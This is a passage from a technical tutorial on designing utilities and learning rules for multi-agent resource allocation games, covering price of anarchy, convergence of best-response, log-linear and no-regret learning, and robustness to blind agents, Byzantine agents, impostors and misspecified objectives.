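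| Coverage, any number of agents | Switching between the two | 0.632, and the optimum is an equilibrium | Local counts and the value of uncovered resources on linked agents' lists |
| Vehicle-target, p = 0.8, ten agents | Optimised by linear program | 0.688 | Local counts; the designer must know p and the largest number of agents |
| Increasing returns, w(j) = j², ten agents | Equal share | 0.10 | Local counts |
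| Affine delay (a cost) | Best constant local toll | 2.15 | Each road's delay function |
| Affine delay (a cost) | Best local toll | 2.012 | Each road's delay function and number of users |
| Affine delay (a cost) | Global toll | 2 | The whole network, every driver's possible routes and the number of users on each road |

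## Choosing how the agents adjust their actions

Once the designer has fixed the utilities, the rule the agents use to revise their choices helps determine whether they settle, which equilibrium they reach and how long they take.

In the earlier problem with two patrols, patrol 1 can cover site A, worth 1, or site B, worth 0.9, and patrol 2 can cover site A or site C, which is worth 0.1. Under marginal contribution, the potential function Φ equals W. The patrols can settle with patrol 1 at A and patrol 2 at C, where W is 1.1, or with patrol 1 at B and patrol 2 at A, where W is 1.9.

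### Best-response dynamics

In best-response dynamics, one agent at a time looks at what the others are doing, works out its utility for each of its actions, and switches to the best one. If no other action would increase its utility, it keeps its current one. In the resource allocation model, the agent needs to know how many others are at each resource it could choose. The agents also need a way of taking turns, such as a fixed order.

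Suppose the patrols start at B and C, where W is 1.0. If patrol 1 moves first, it leaves B for A and raises its utility from 0.9 to 1.0. Patrol 2 would now add nothing at A, so it stays at C, and W remains at 1.1. If patrol 2 moves first, it leaves C for A. Patrol 1 then stays at B, and W is 1.9. The order has the opposite effect if both patrols start at A. W then ends at 1.9 if patrol 1 moves first and at 1.1 if patrol 2 does.

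In a finite potential game, the process always ends at a pure Nash equilibrium if every agent keeps getting turns, because each improving move raises Φ, so no joint action can repeat. If every improving move raises Φ by at least δ, the process takes at most (Φ_max − Φ_min)/δ moves. For the two patrols, this bound is 0.9/0.1 = 9, although one move is always enough.

### How long best response can take

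With many agents, the path to an equilibrium can be very long. *Congestion Games with Complementarities* (2017) cites congestion games in which a sequence of improving moves has exponential length. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) notes that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, so no fast algorithm of any kind is known. The problem remains PLS-complete for routing with linear delays if drivers have different origins and destinations. According to *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008), the PLS-completeness proofs use "tight" reductions, which imply that step-by-step improvement, such as best response, can itself take exponential time. A good price of anarchy is of little use if the agents need that long to reach an equilibrium.

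Best response is fast if each agent's permitted actions are the bases of a matroid. This means that all of an agent's actions contain the same number of resources, and that the agent can turn any action into any other by swapping one resource at a time, with a permitted action at every stage. Picking any one site or any five items from a list meets this condition. A choice between {r₁} and {r₂, r₃} does not, because the actions differ in size. Routes through a road network usually don't meet it either, since a driver who changes route may have to swap several roads at once.

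Under this condition, Paccagnan gives a limit of n² · m · k best responses, where n is the number of agents, m is the number of resources and k is the most resources any action can use. The limit is 1,100 for the ten patrols and eleven sites. For the earlier simulation of data caches, it is 100² × 1,000 × 5, or 50 million, although Paccagnan and colleagues never needed more than 11 rounds, or 1,100 individual responses. *Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (2015) notes that the matroid condition is necessary to guarantee polynomial time based only on the structure of the agents' action sets.

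If a problem lacks this structure, the designer can accept an approximate equilibrium. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) describes a polynomial-time algorithm for linear costs that finds a joint action from which no agent can cut its cost by more than a factor of slightly over 2. With arbitrary costs, even an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete to find, however loose the approximation. A factor of 2 also does a lot of damage to the guarantee. With the earlier smoothness values for affine delays, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, the bound on total delay rises from 2.5 times the minimum to

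2λ/(1 − 2μ) = 10.

A designer may instead want a stronger condition than ordinary equilibrium, such as perfect equilibrium, which allows for small mistakes by the agents. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) shows that agents making improving moves can take exponentially many steps to reach a perfect equilibrium, but that they reach one quickly when they all choose from the same matroid.

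### Log-linear learning

Agents that only ever make improving moves cannot leave a poor equilibrium. Log-linear learning lets them make occasional mistakes. At each turn, one randomly selected agent revises its action, and it picks action b with a probability proportional to

exp( Uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) / T ).

The agents in the bar experiment used the same formula, but with estimates in place of exact utilities. Lowering the temperature T makes mistakes rarer. In log-linear learning, an agent needs the same information as in best-response dynamics, but in a variant called binary log-linear learning, it needs only two utility values per turn because it compares its current action with one alternative drawn at random.

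In a potential game, we can work out how much time the agents spend at each joint action. Take two joint actions a and b that differ only in agent i's choice. The probability of moving from a to b, divided by the probability of moving from b to a, is

exp( [Uᵢ(b) − Uᵢ(a)] / T ) = exp( [Φ(b) − Φ(a)] / T ).

In the long run, the flows between every such pair balance if the share of time at each joint action is

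π(a) = exp( Φ(a)/T ) / Σ exp( Φ(a′)/T ), summed over all joint actions a′.

For the two patrols, this gives the following shares.

| Patrol 1 | Patrol 2 | W | Share of time, T = 0.5 | Share of time, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 1.9 | 65% | 99.9% |
| A | C | 1.1 | 13% | 0.03% |
| A | A | 1.0 | 11% | 0.01% |
| B | C | 1.0 | 11% | 0.01% |

The starting point and the order of moves no longer matter in the long run. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024) note in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* that several other rules reach an equilibrium in potential games, but that only log-linear learning and its variants are known to favour the equilibrium that maximises Φ.

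The best choice of utility therefore depends on how the agents adjust their actions. Marginal contribution suits agents that use log-linear learning at a low temperature, while Gairing's rule is safer for coverage problems if the agents use best response and may stop at any equilibrium.

### The price of a low temperature

A lower temperature makes poor equilibria rarer in the long run but harder to leave. The last column of this table gives the average number of turns the two patrols take to move from the poor equilibrium to the optimum.

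| Temperature | Long-run share of time at the optimum | Turns to reach the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 8 |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | 300 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 44,000 |

To leave the poor equilibrium, one patrol has to accept a loss of 0.1. It does so with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.1/T)), which is 27% at a temperature of 0.1 and about 1 in 22,000 at 0.01. Lowering the temperature below 0.1 therefore adds a lot of time here for almost no gain.

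The wait grows quickly if several agents have to accept a loss before any of them gains. In the earlier example, two robots can move a crate worth 10 together or do small jobs worth 0.1 each alone. With marginal contribution and a temperature of 0.1, they also need about 8 turns on average to start moving the crate. If the crate needs ten robots, nine must give up their small jobs before the tenth has a reason to join, and the average wait is over 200,000 turns.

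Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, proved general limits on the mixing time, the number of turns until the agents' behaviour is close to its long-run distribution from any starting point. With n agents, at most m actions each and a potential that varies by ΔΦ in total, the mixing time is at most

2mn · exp(ΔΦ/T) · (ln 4 + ΔΦ/T + n ln m).

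For the two patrols at a temperature of 0.1, the formula gives about 760,000 turns. This is far too high because the formula uses the full range of Φ, 0.9, while the patrols only have to get past a dip of 0.1. But Auletta and colleagues also constructed games in which the number of turns does grow exponentially with the full range at low temperatures. A designer who knows only the range of Φ cannot tell which case applies and has to examine the dips or simulate the system.

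Mixing is faster in some cases. At a high enough temperature, the mixing time grows only in proportion to n log n, although the agents then choose almost at random. If every agent has an action that is best whatever the others do, the mixing time has an upper bound that does not depend on the temperature. The ten patrols under equal sharing meet this condition, but their best action is always to crowd the shared site.

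Maddux and colleagues bounded the time until the expected potential is within a chosen distance ε of its maximum. In general, this time grows exponentially with the number of agents, which they consider unavoidable because maximising the potential is itself NP-hard. It grows only polynomially if the agents are interchangeable and the number of actions is fixed. For example, 100 agents with four actions each have about 10⁶⁰ joint actions, but only 176,851 possible counts of how many agents choose each action. Binary log-linear learning needs less information than the full version, and its time bound is just eight times longer. The guarantee still holds if the agents' utilities contain small errors, but the size of error that the proof allows shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

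### Learning from payoffs alone

Best response and log-linear learning both require an agent to know the payoff it would have received from an action it did not take. But a driver usually knows only how long today's journey took. In payoff-based learning, agents use only their own past actions and the payoffs they received.

Q-learning is a common example. The agent keeps an estimate Q(b) of the payoff from each action b. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random. In the simplest form, after receiving a payoff r from action b, it updates the estimate to

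Q(b) + α · [r − Q(b)],

where the learning rate α determines how strongly it reacts to the latest result.

The learning rate can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose the two patrols are at the poor equilibrium, with accurate estimates and α = 0.2. Patrol 2 experiments with site A, and both patrols receive 0. Patrol 1's estimate for A falls from 1.0 to 0.8, below the 0.9 it expects at B, so it moves to B. When patrol 2 next tries A, the site will probably be free. If so, patrol 2 receives 1.0, and its estimate for A rises from 0 to 0.2, above the 0.1 it expects at C. It stays at A, and W is 1.9. With α = 0.05, the first experiment would have lowered patrol 1's estimate only to 0.95, and patrol 1 would have stayed at A.

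Overreacting to one bad result helps here but is not reliable in general. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) point out in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* that Q-learners need not converge to an equilibrium, and that the outcome depends on the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the structure of the problem. In a payoff-based version of log-linear learning, an agent tries another action for one round, compares the two payoffs, and uses the log-linear formula to choose between the two actions.

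### No-regret learning

No-regret rules make an agent's average regret approach zero over time, so the smoothness bound applies to the average of W even if the agents never settle. One standard rule is multiplicative weights, in which the agent gives each action a weight and picks actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that increases with the payoff that action would have earned. The basic version needs to know this payoff for every action, but other versions need only the payoff the agent received. The agents do not have to take turns.

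Low regret also rules out some bad behaviour. When the ten patrols all revised their choices at once, each earned 0 in one round and 0.1 in the next, averaging 0.05. A patrol that stayed at the shared site throughout would have averaged 0.55, so each patrol's regret was 0.5 per round. Agents with vanishing regret cannot keep repeating this cycle.

However, low regret does not help agents leave a poor equilibrium. If patrol 1 stays at A and patrol 2 at C forever, neither has any regret.

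| Rule | What an agent needs to know | Outcome in a potential game |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Its utility for each of its actions, given what the others are doing now | A pure equilibrium, possibly after exponentially many moves |
| Log-linear | The same, or two utility values per turn in the binary version | Mostly the maximum of Φ at a low temperature, possibly after a very long wait |
| Q-learning | Its own payoffs | Often close to an equilibrium, with no general guarantee |
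| No-regret | What each action would have earned, or only its own payoffs in some versions | Average W within the smoothness bound, perhaps without settling |

### Do agents reach the worst equilibria?

Piliouras, Gemp, Liu and Marris argue in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (July 2026) that the standard worst cases give little information about how learning agents behave. They use the earlier routing problem with three drivers and six roads as one example. In its bad equilibrium, a driver who switches alone from the long route to the short one still takes 5, so nobody gains by switching.

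But the short route is never slower, and it is faster as soon as any other driver takes it. If one driver switches, a second can cut its journey from 5 to 3 by following, and the third can then cut its journey from 6 to 2. Drivers who choose the short route even occasionally will therefore learn to prefer it and move away from the bad equilibrium.

Piliouras and colleagues prove that the same is true of the other standard examples that show the congestion-game bounds are tight. The worst equilibrium in each is a strict saddle of the potential function, a point from which the potential decreases in at least one direction. Under a broad class of smooth learning rules, the starting points that lead to it have measure zero, so a randomly chosen start has no chance of ending there.

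Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, reached a related conclusion in September 2026. They measure how firmly an equilibrium holds by its stability margin. This is the total extra cost the agents would face if each switched alone to its part of the optimum, divided by the total cost at the equilibrium:

S = Σ [ Cᵢ(oᵢ, e₋ᵢ) − Cᵢ(e) ] / C(e).

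They proved that at any equilibrium that attains the exact price of anarchy, with or without local tolls, every agent is indifferent between its current action and its part of the optimum, so S = 0. A larger margin implies a more efficient equilibrium. Without tolls, an earlier smoothness argument shows this in one line. The switching costs add up to (1 + S) · C(e), and smoothness limits them to λ · C(o) + μ · C(e), so

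C(e)/C(o) ≤ λ/(1 − μ + S).

For affine delays, the bound is 2.5 when S = 0, about 2.2 when S = 0.1 and about 1.4 when S = 0.5. Hill and colleagues developed a linear program that gives tighter bounds in some cases and also covers tolls. The program's size grows exponentially with the number of agents, and they compared tolls using eight agents.

They conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare, and that agents may avoid them by choosing randomly among their equally good actions. This is plausible for the exact worst case, but equilibria that are nearly as bad can be strict. For example, suppose each short route in the six-road problem has an extra stretch of its own that always takes 0.01. Switching alone now lengthens a driver's trip from 5 to 5.01, so no driver is indifferent. The ratio falls only from 2.5 to 5/2.01, or about 2.49.

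How often agents reach a strict but poor equilibrium depends on where they start. Suppose the two patrols choose at random, and each steadily shifts probability towards its better site at a rate equal to the difference in utility. Let x be the probability that patrol 1 is at B and y the probability that patrol 2 is at A. Patrol 1's advantage at B is y − 0.1, and patrol 2's advantage at A is x − 0.1, so x + y changes at the rate

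x + y − 0.2.

The patrols end at the poor equilibrium only if x + y starts below 0.2, which is true of 2% of starting points. If B is worth 0.99 and C is worth 0.01, the poor equilibrium achieves only 51% of the optimum, but just 0.02% of starting points lead to it. A random start becomes less likely to lead to the poor equilibrium as the problem approaches the worst case.

The price of anarchy is useful because its guarantee holds whichever equilibrium the agents reach. A designer seldom controls the starting point, and real starting points are not random draws. The two patrols, starting from B and C, reached the poor equilibrium by ordinary best response because patrol 1 moved first. Forecasting typical performance requires assumptions about the starting point and the learning rule that the guarantee does not need. The guarantee remains correct despite the instability results, though they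 are a good reason not to read the price of anarchy as a forecast.

### When play does not settle

The defence fails if the agents never reach an equilibrium. Smoothness still helps if their regret is low, but if the agents react too strongly, both their regret and the system's costs can stay high.

Piliouras and colleagues demonstrate this with a very large population of drivers and two identical roads. The delay on each road is xᵖ, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The only equilibrium is an even split, which is also the optimum. The drivers use multiplicative weights, and each day they multiply a road's weight by exp(−a · delay), where a measures how responsive they are. The even split is stable only if

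a < 2ᵖ⁺¹/p.

For linear delays (p = 1), the threshold for a is 4. Suppose 60% of drivers start on the first road. With a = 2, that share falls to 50.1% the next day. With a = 8, it goes from 60% to 23%, then 96%, then 1%. The share eventually alternates between about 98% and 2%, because almost all of the drivers avoid the road that was busy the day before. Their average delay is then 1.92 times the minimum, even though the equilibrium would achieve that minimum.

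As a grows, the average delay approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum. For fourth-power delays that is 16 times, whereas the price of anarchy for such delays with a very large population is only about 2.15. This is consistent with the smoothness bound because the drivers' regret is high. In the linear example with a = 8, a driver who stayed on one road would have an average delay of 0.5, compared with about 0.96 for the population.

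On two identical roads, the drivers settle into a two-day cycle. With unequal roads, learning can become chaotic, so that traffic never repeats and tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different sequences. The long-run average delay may still be the same on both roads, so averages can hide large daily swings in traffic. Piliouras and colleagues also constructed a game with six agents, each with two actions, in which play is chaotic even though the agents' regret vanishes quickly. That example requires a perfectly symmetrical start, but small disturbances push the agents into various cycles instead of an equilibrium.

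Lower learning rates prevent the swings on the two roads, but the right rate depends on the whole system. If drivers respond to delays that grow with the actual number of cars, a is roughly the learning rate times Nᵖ for N drivers. With fourth-power delays, doubling the number of drivers means dividing the learning rate by 16 to keep a the same. Piliouras and colleagues consider such tuning unrealistic for independent drivers, who do not know how many others there are. The operator of a drone fleet can set the learning rate or make the drones take turns, but it has to revise the rate when the fleet grows. Lower rates also slow convergence. Piliouras and colleagues estimate that with m routes and a standard schedule of falling learning rates, convergence takes on the order of m²ᵖ rounds, or 100 million for ten routes and fourth-power delays.

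### The price of learning

Michailidis and colleagues proposed a measure of what a system loses while its agents are still learning. The price of learning at step t is the expected total cost of the agents' current behaviour, divided by the lowest possible total cost:

PoL(t) = C(behaviour at step t) / C(optimum).

This measure is at least 1, and lower is better, as with the price of anarchy for costs. But it describes one learning process at one moment, so unlike the price of anarchy, it gives no guarantee for other problems.

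The simulation had 200 commuters, half from each of two starting points, who used Q-learning to choose routes to a common destination. Each run lasted 10,000 steps and was repeated with 40 random seeds. The commuters explored less over time. In some experiments, everyone had the same learning rate. In others, the average rate was 0.2, but one group's rate was up to five times the other's.

One network was a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. The road raises the total travel time at equilibrium from 300 to 400, although the optimum remains 300. When the commuters learned at equal rates, their total travel time settled between these values, so they did better than at equilibrium. When the rates were unequal, the total was similar, but the faster learners had persistently shorter journeys.

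The other network was a simplified Amsterdam metro at three stages: before the North–South line opened in 2018, after it opened, and with a hypothetical new connection between the west and Amstel station. At all three stages the equilibrium is optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. With equal learning rates, the price of learning was well above 1 early on but eventually fell to 1. With very unequal rates, it stayed above 1 for thousands of steps at the first two stages. At the third stage, for some ratios of learning rates, it never fell to 1, and the slower learners had longer journeys.

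The metro results come from one learning rule on a small network, and Michailidis and colleagues used different learning rates to represent differences in commuters' resources. A designer can give all agents the same rate only if the designer controls them all. In the third stage, the price of anarchy was perfect but the system was still inefficient, because the agents did not reach the equilibrium to which the price of anarchy applies.

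## Testing the design against missing information, faulty agents and a wrong objective

The guarantees so far assume that every agent can count the others at the sites it could choose, acts on its assigned utility, and works from the right W. In practice, terrain and jamming block messages, vehicles break down, attackers send false reports, and a site's true value may differ from its programmed value. A designer can work out in advance how much each of these problems weakens a guarantee.

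### Agents that cannot see one another

An information graph records which agents can observe the actions of which others. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, write Mᵢ for the set of agents that agent i can observe, including itself. The agent's utility has the usual form but counts only the agents in Mᵢ:

Uᵢ(a) = Σ vᵣ · fᵢ(number of agents in Mᵢ that choose r), summed over the resources r in aᵢ.

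The agent therefore behaves as if the agents it cannot see did not exist. A link may work in only one direction. For example, a patrol with a broken receiver cannot see the others, but they can still see it.

Suppose three patrols cover three sites, and each patrol's utility is its marginal contribution. Site A is worth 1, and sites B and C are worth 0.9 each. Patrol 1 can reach only A, patrol 2 can reach A or B, and patrol 3 can reach A or C.

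| Who sees whom | Patrol 1 | Patrol 2 | Patrol 3 | W | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | A | B | C | 2.8 | 100% |
| Patrol 3 sees nobody | A | B | A | 1.9 | 68% |
| Patrols 2 and 3 see nobody | A | A | A | 1.0 | 36% |

In the second row, patrol 3 goes to A because it does not know that patrol 1 is there. Changing f would not help, because patrol 3 counts only itself at either site and so chooses A by comparing 1 × f(1) with 0.9 × f(1).

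The same argument limits what any utilities can guarantee. Suppose two sites are worth 1 each, patrol 1 can reach only the first, and patrol 2 can reach both but cannot see patrol 1. Patrol 2 values the two sites equally, so it may stay at the first, leaving W at 1 instead of 2. Singh and Brown proved that for coverage problems, no utilities can guarantee more than 1/2 if even one agent cannot see one other. With full information, Gairing's rule guarantees at least 0.632, but it loses this advantage over marginal contribution if one agent in a team of a thousand cannot see one other.

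Further losses depend on the graph. Singh and Brown call an agent blind if it sees no other agents but is visible to others, and isolated if it sees no other agents and none see it. If κ of the n agents are blind or isolated and the rest see everyone except the isolated agents, no utilities can guarantee more than the larger of 1/(1 + κ) and 1/n. Marginal contribution reaches this limit if at least one agent is blind. The table applies the results to ten agents.

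| Communication | Upper limit for any utilities | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Some links missing, but in every pair at least one agent sees the other | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One blind agent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three blind agents | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three isolated agents | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Nobody sees anyone | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first row shows that one-way links are enough to keep marginal contribution's usual guarantee of one half, so a designer with limited bandwidth can leave out up to half of the links. *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information* (2017) and *The Impact of Information in Greedy Submodular Maximization* (2018) study a related setting, in which agents choose only once, in turn, and see only some of the earlier choices. The 2018 paper found that the agents' worst-case performance falls roughly in proportion to the size of the largest group of agents that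 decide independently. When information is hard to share, the best design divides the agents into equal groups and lets each agent see all the earlier choices in its own group.

### A linear program for any graph

For other graphs and objectives, Singh and Brown extended the dual program that gives the price of anarchy under full information. They put two agents in the same class if both see the same agents and the same agents see both of them. The program minimises M subject to

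w(B) + Σ t_c · [a_c · f_c(A_c) − b_c · f_c(A_c + 1)] ≤ M · w(A), summed over the classes c,

for every way in which agents could use a resource. Here A is the number of agents at the resource at the equilibrium, B is the number there at the optimum, and A_c is how many of the equilibrium users class c can see. Within class c, a_c agents use the resource only at the equilibrium and b_c only at the optimum. The price of anarchy is again 1/M.

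Each class needs its own multiplier t_c, because agents with different information respond to different counts. The program stays small if there are few classes. With fifteen agents, three of them blind, it has 18,560 constraints. If all fifteen have different information, it has 4¹⁵, or about a billion.

Singh and Brown used the program to test what happens when a link fails and the agents keep the utilities that were best under full information. They tried objectives of the form w(j) = jᵈ, with d between 0 and 1, and various numbers of blind or isolated agents. The old utilities performed almost as well as the best possible ones for the damaged network. Marginal contribution did slightly better than the old utilities at d = 0.25 and worse at d = 0.75. These are numerical results for particular networks, but they suggest that a designer need not prepare a separate f for every possible failure.

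Missing links also do less damage when returns diminish slowly. If fifteen blind agents all choose the same resource when each could have had an equally valuable one to itself, they produce 1/15 (about 7%) of the optimum for coverage, but 15^0.75/15 (about 51%) when d = 0.75.

Singh and Brown proved that, with increasing returns, the utility f(j) = 1, which ignores the other agents, gives the best possible guarantee on every information graph. That guarantee is n/w(n), the same as under full information. Each agent picks the action with the highest total value, so a lost message cannot change its choice and an equilibrium always exists. Equal sharing may still do better whenever communication works.

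### When no equilibrium exists

For some graphs of which agents see each other, no pure equilibrium exists. *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (Wesley and Brown, 2026) gives an example with three agents and two sites, worth 1.00 and 0.01. Agent A sees only C, B sees only A, and C sees only B. Under marginal contribution, each agent prefers the better site unless the agent it sees is already there. In an equilibrium, each agent would have to choose a different site from the agent it sees. This is impossible with two sites, so the agents never stop switching.

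Singh and Brown's guarantee of one half applies when one agent in every pair sees the other, as here, but it covers only problems that have a pure equilibrium. They define the ratio as 1 for a problem without one, so a designer who searched for the best f on such a graph might choose a rule that scores well because it leaves no equilibria. The search is safe for networks of blind, isolated and fully informed agents, where an equilibrium exists for every f.

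Endless switching can be harmless. If the three agents take turns moving, at least one of them is at each site after every move, so W stays at its maximum of 1.01. The switching would matter if travel took time or fuel.

### Experiments with deteriorating communication

Wesley and Brown tested how often these problems occur. They generated 18,000 random coverage problems with two to six agents and two to nine sites, each site with a random value between 0 and 1. Each agent could choose one site from a random list. They then removed links from the information graph one at a time until no agent could see any other, which produced over 270,000 problems. The agents used marginal contribution and took turns making their best response. The researchers tried every order of play.

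With full information, the worst equilibrium averaged 95.2% of the optimum, and the average equilibrium 98.1%. Best response averaged 98.5%, so it tended to find the better equilibria. No equilibrium was below 51.5%. Across all levels of communication, the worst result was half the optimum or less in 3.93% of the problems.

Among the 77,364 problems whose full-information version had equilibria of different values, about 5.85% had no pure equilibrium when information was missing. This happened more often when agents shared more sites. Removing further links brought equilibria back because it broke the cycles in the information graph.

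These results are encouraging for small teams, but random problems are an easy test. An agent loses nothing by not seeing another if the two have no sites in common, and in nearly half of the original problems all the equilibria had the same value. Blindness does the most damage when all the agents can reach one especially valuable site, as in the patrol example. A designer should repeat the experiment with sites and action lists from the real application.

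### Random choices as insurance

Blind agents do badly because they all make the same choice. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) describes the worst cases with compromised agents as fragile and suggests that algorithms could exploit this fragility. In *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) examined whether one temperature for log-linear learning can work well with and without communication.

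In their test problem, one of 100 agents can go only to a central site worth 1. Each of the other 99 can go there or to one of its own private sites, with one worth 0.75, one worth 0.25 and 25 worth 0.01 each. The log-linear formula gives the following long-run averages as a share of the optimum.

| Temperature | Everyone sees everyone | Nobody sees anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 1.3% |
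| 0.107 | 97% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 21% |

Hill and colleagues suggest a temperature of 0.107, which gives up 3% of the optimum when communication works and raises the result from about 1% to 10% when it fails. They prove that every problem has a temperature that keeps performance nearly optimal with communication and above zero without it. But no method of choosing the temperature guarantees a fixed share of the optimum on all problems without communication. If the temperature is too low, blind agents crowd the central site, and if it is too high, they scatter among sites that are worth almost nothing.

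Insurance of this kind is most useful when agents cannot tell that communication has failed. Hill and colleagues mention randomised rules that achieve about 63% of the optimum on average without communication, but do no better when communication works. Agents that can detect a failure could switch to such a rule and use marginal contribution the rest of the time.

### Stuck and unpredictable agents

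In the resource allocation model, an agent stuck at one site is an agent with a single permitted action. The price of anarchy covers every possible list of permitted actions, so the guarantee still holds if the other agents can see where the stuck agent is. The outcome is then compared with the best arrangement that has the stuck agent in place. If the objective has diminishing returns and never falls as agents are added, the value of that arrangement is below the original optimum by at most the stuck agent's marginal contribution to the original optimum.

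Byzantine agents, which may behave in any way, are harder to plan for. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2008) proves that in valid utility games where extra agents never lower W, no-regret agents keep their guarantee of half the best W they could achieve on their own, however many Byzantine agents join.

This follows from Vetta's argument. The well-behaved agents' utilities still add up to no more than W, and each would still receive at least its marginal contribution if it switched to its part of the optimum. Summing over these agents alone gives the same bound. Marginal-contribution and equal-sharing utilities both meet these conditions when returns diminish. The result does not cover an agent that destroys value, such as one that rams other vehicles. Blum and colleagues note that in some other games, Byzantine agents can make the outcome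 arbitrarily bad.

The damage a faulty agent can do also depends on how the other agents adjust their choices. In *The Price of Uncertainty*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour studied games in which each agent chooses one of several options and splits its cost equally with everyone else who chose it. They found that a single Byzantine agent can lead agents using best response from an equilibrium near the lowest possible cost to one that costs about n times as much. Joining an option lowers everyone else's share of its cost, so a Byzantine agent can make an expensive option look attractive. Other games, including routing with linear delays, are much more resistant if the agents move in random order and the Byzantine agents can do only limited damage directly.

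### Impostors

An attacker may not need to control a real agent. In the example of ten patrols and eleven sites, an attacker could broadcast one false message that an eleventh patrol is at the shared site. Under marginal contribution, every real patrol would then compute a utility of 0 there and stay at its private site, cutting W from 2.0 to 1.0. The half guarantee for Byzantine agents offers no protection beyond this, because it counts the value that such an agent's reported action would add, and a false patrol adds none.

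| Rule | W without the impostor | W with one impostor | Impostors that could empty the shared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Gairing's rule | 1.4 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Equal share | 1.1 | 1.1 or 1.2 | 10 |

Rules that reward extra agents are less vulnerable to deception, but here they are less efficient when there is no attack. A designer who wants to keep using marginal contribution should have agents authenticate their messages or confirm with their own sensors that a site is occupied.

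Most of the theory on impostors concerns coordination. *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) studies agents that each choose between two conventions, x and y, such as two radio channels. Two neighbours receive 1 + α each if both choose x, where α > 0 is the advantage of x, 1 each if both choose y, and nothing if they differ. W is the sum of these payoffs. The agents use log-linear learning at a very low temperature, which normally leads them all to x. The attacker adds impostors that always choose y, each looking like an extra neighbour to one agent.

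Suppose n agents form a ring and k impostors each stay with one agent. The potential is n(1 + α) if all the agents choose x and n + k if they all choose y. All the agents end up choosing y if the impostors are spread evenly around the ring and k/n is greater than α. In a ring of 100 agents with α = 0.4, this takes more than 40 impostors.

A single impostor that moves to a random agent at every step can do the same. An agent that leaves x when everyone else is there loses 2(1 + α) from its two neighbours but gains 1 from the impostor, for a net loss of 1 + 2α. An agent that leaves y when the impostor is elsewhere loses 2. After either first move, the new convention can spread around the ring without any agent accepting a loss, if the impostor appears or stays away at the right times. Leaving x is therefore easier than leaving y when 1 + 2α < 2, or α < 0.5.

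The table gives the values of α below which impostors can move a ring of 100 agents to y.

| Impostors | Fixed in place | Moving at random | Moving in response to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

When all the agents choose y, W is 1/(1 + α) of its maximum, so three well-directed impostors can reduce W by almost half in a team of 100. These are long-run results, and the move to y may be slow. In simulations of a ten-agent ring with one randomly moving impostor, Brown and colleagues found that the agents took nearly 100 times as long to reach y with α = 0.6 as with α = 0.4.

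More links make agents harder to mislead, because each impostor competes with more real neighbours. Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, studied rings where each agent is linked to its k nearest neighbours on either side. An attacker that does not know the network cannot do any damage if α is at least 1/k. With α = 0.4, links to the three nearest agents on each side are enough.

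### Utilities that resist one fault but not another

A designer can also exaggerate the advantage of x in the agents' utilities to make the agents harder to mislead. Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden (2019), in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games*, worked out the loss this can cause. They considered one attacker that attaches to every agent an impostor playing either x or y, and another that permanently fixes some agents at x or y. The table gives the largest possible loss over all connected networks when the true advantage of x is 0.25.

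| Advantage of x in the utilities | Worst loss from impostors | Worst loss from stuck agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the true value) | 60% | 0% |
| 0.67 | 47% | 25% |
| 1.00 | 20% | 37.5% |
| Just above 1.50 | 0% | 50% |

With the true value, the potential function is W/2, so at a low temperature the other agents find the best response to those that are stuck. If the value is exaggerated, the other agents may keep choosing x even when most of their neighbours are stuck at y.

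Choosing the utilities at random improves the trade-off if the attacker has to commit before seeing the result. If the designer tosses a coin to choose between 0.25 and a value just above 1.50, the worst expected loss is 30% from impostors and 25% from stuck agents. A fixed value with the same 25% worst loss from stuck agents has a worst loss of 47% from impostors. The designer still has to judge which fault is more likely, since no single setting removes both risks.

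### When W is wrong

The method takes W as given, so agents can follow their utilities perfectly and still serve the wrong objective. (Agents that do not maximise what the designer assigned are a separate problem.) Let Ŵ be the objective that the designer used and W the true one, and suppose that for every joint action a,

(1 − δ) · W(a) ≤ Ŵ(a) ≤ (1 + δ) · W(a).

If the design guarantees a fraction g of the best Ŵ, then at any equilibrium e, compared with the true optimum o,

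W(e) ≥ Ŵ(e)/(1 + δ) ≥ g · Ŵ(o)/(1 + δ) ≥ g · [(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)] · W(o).

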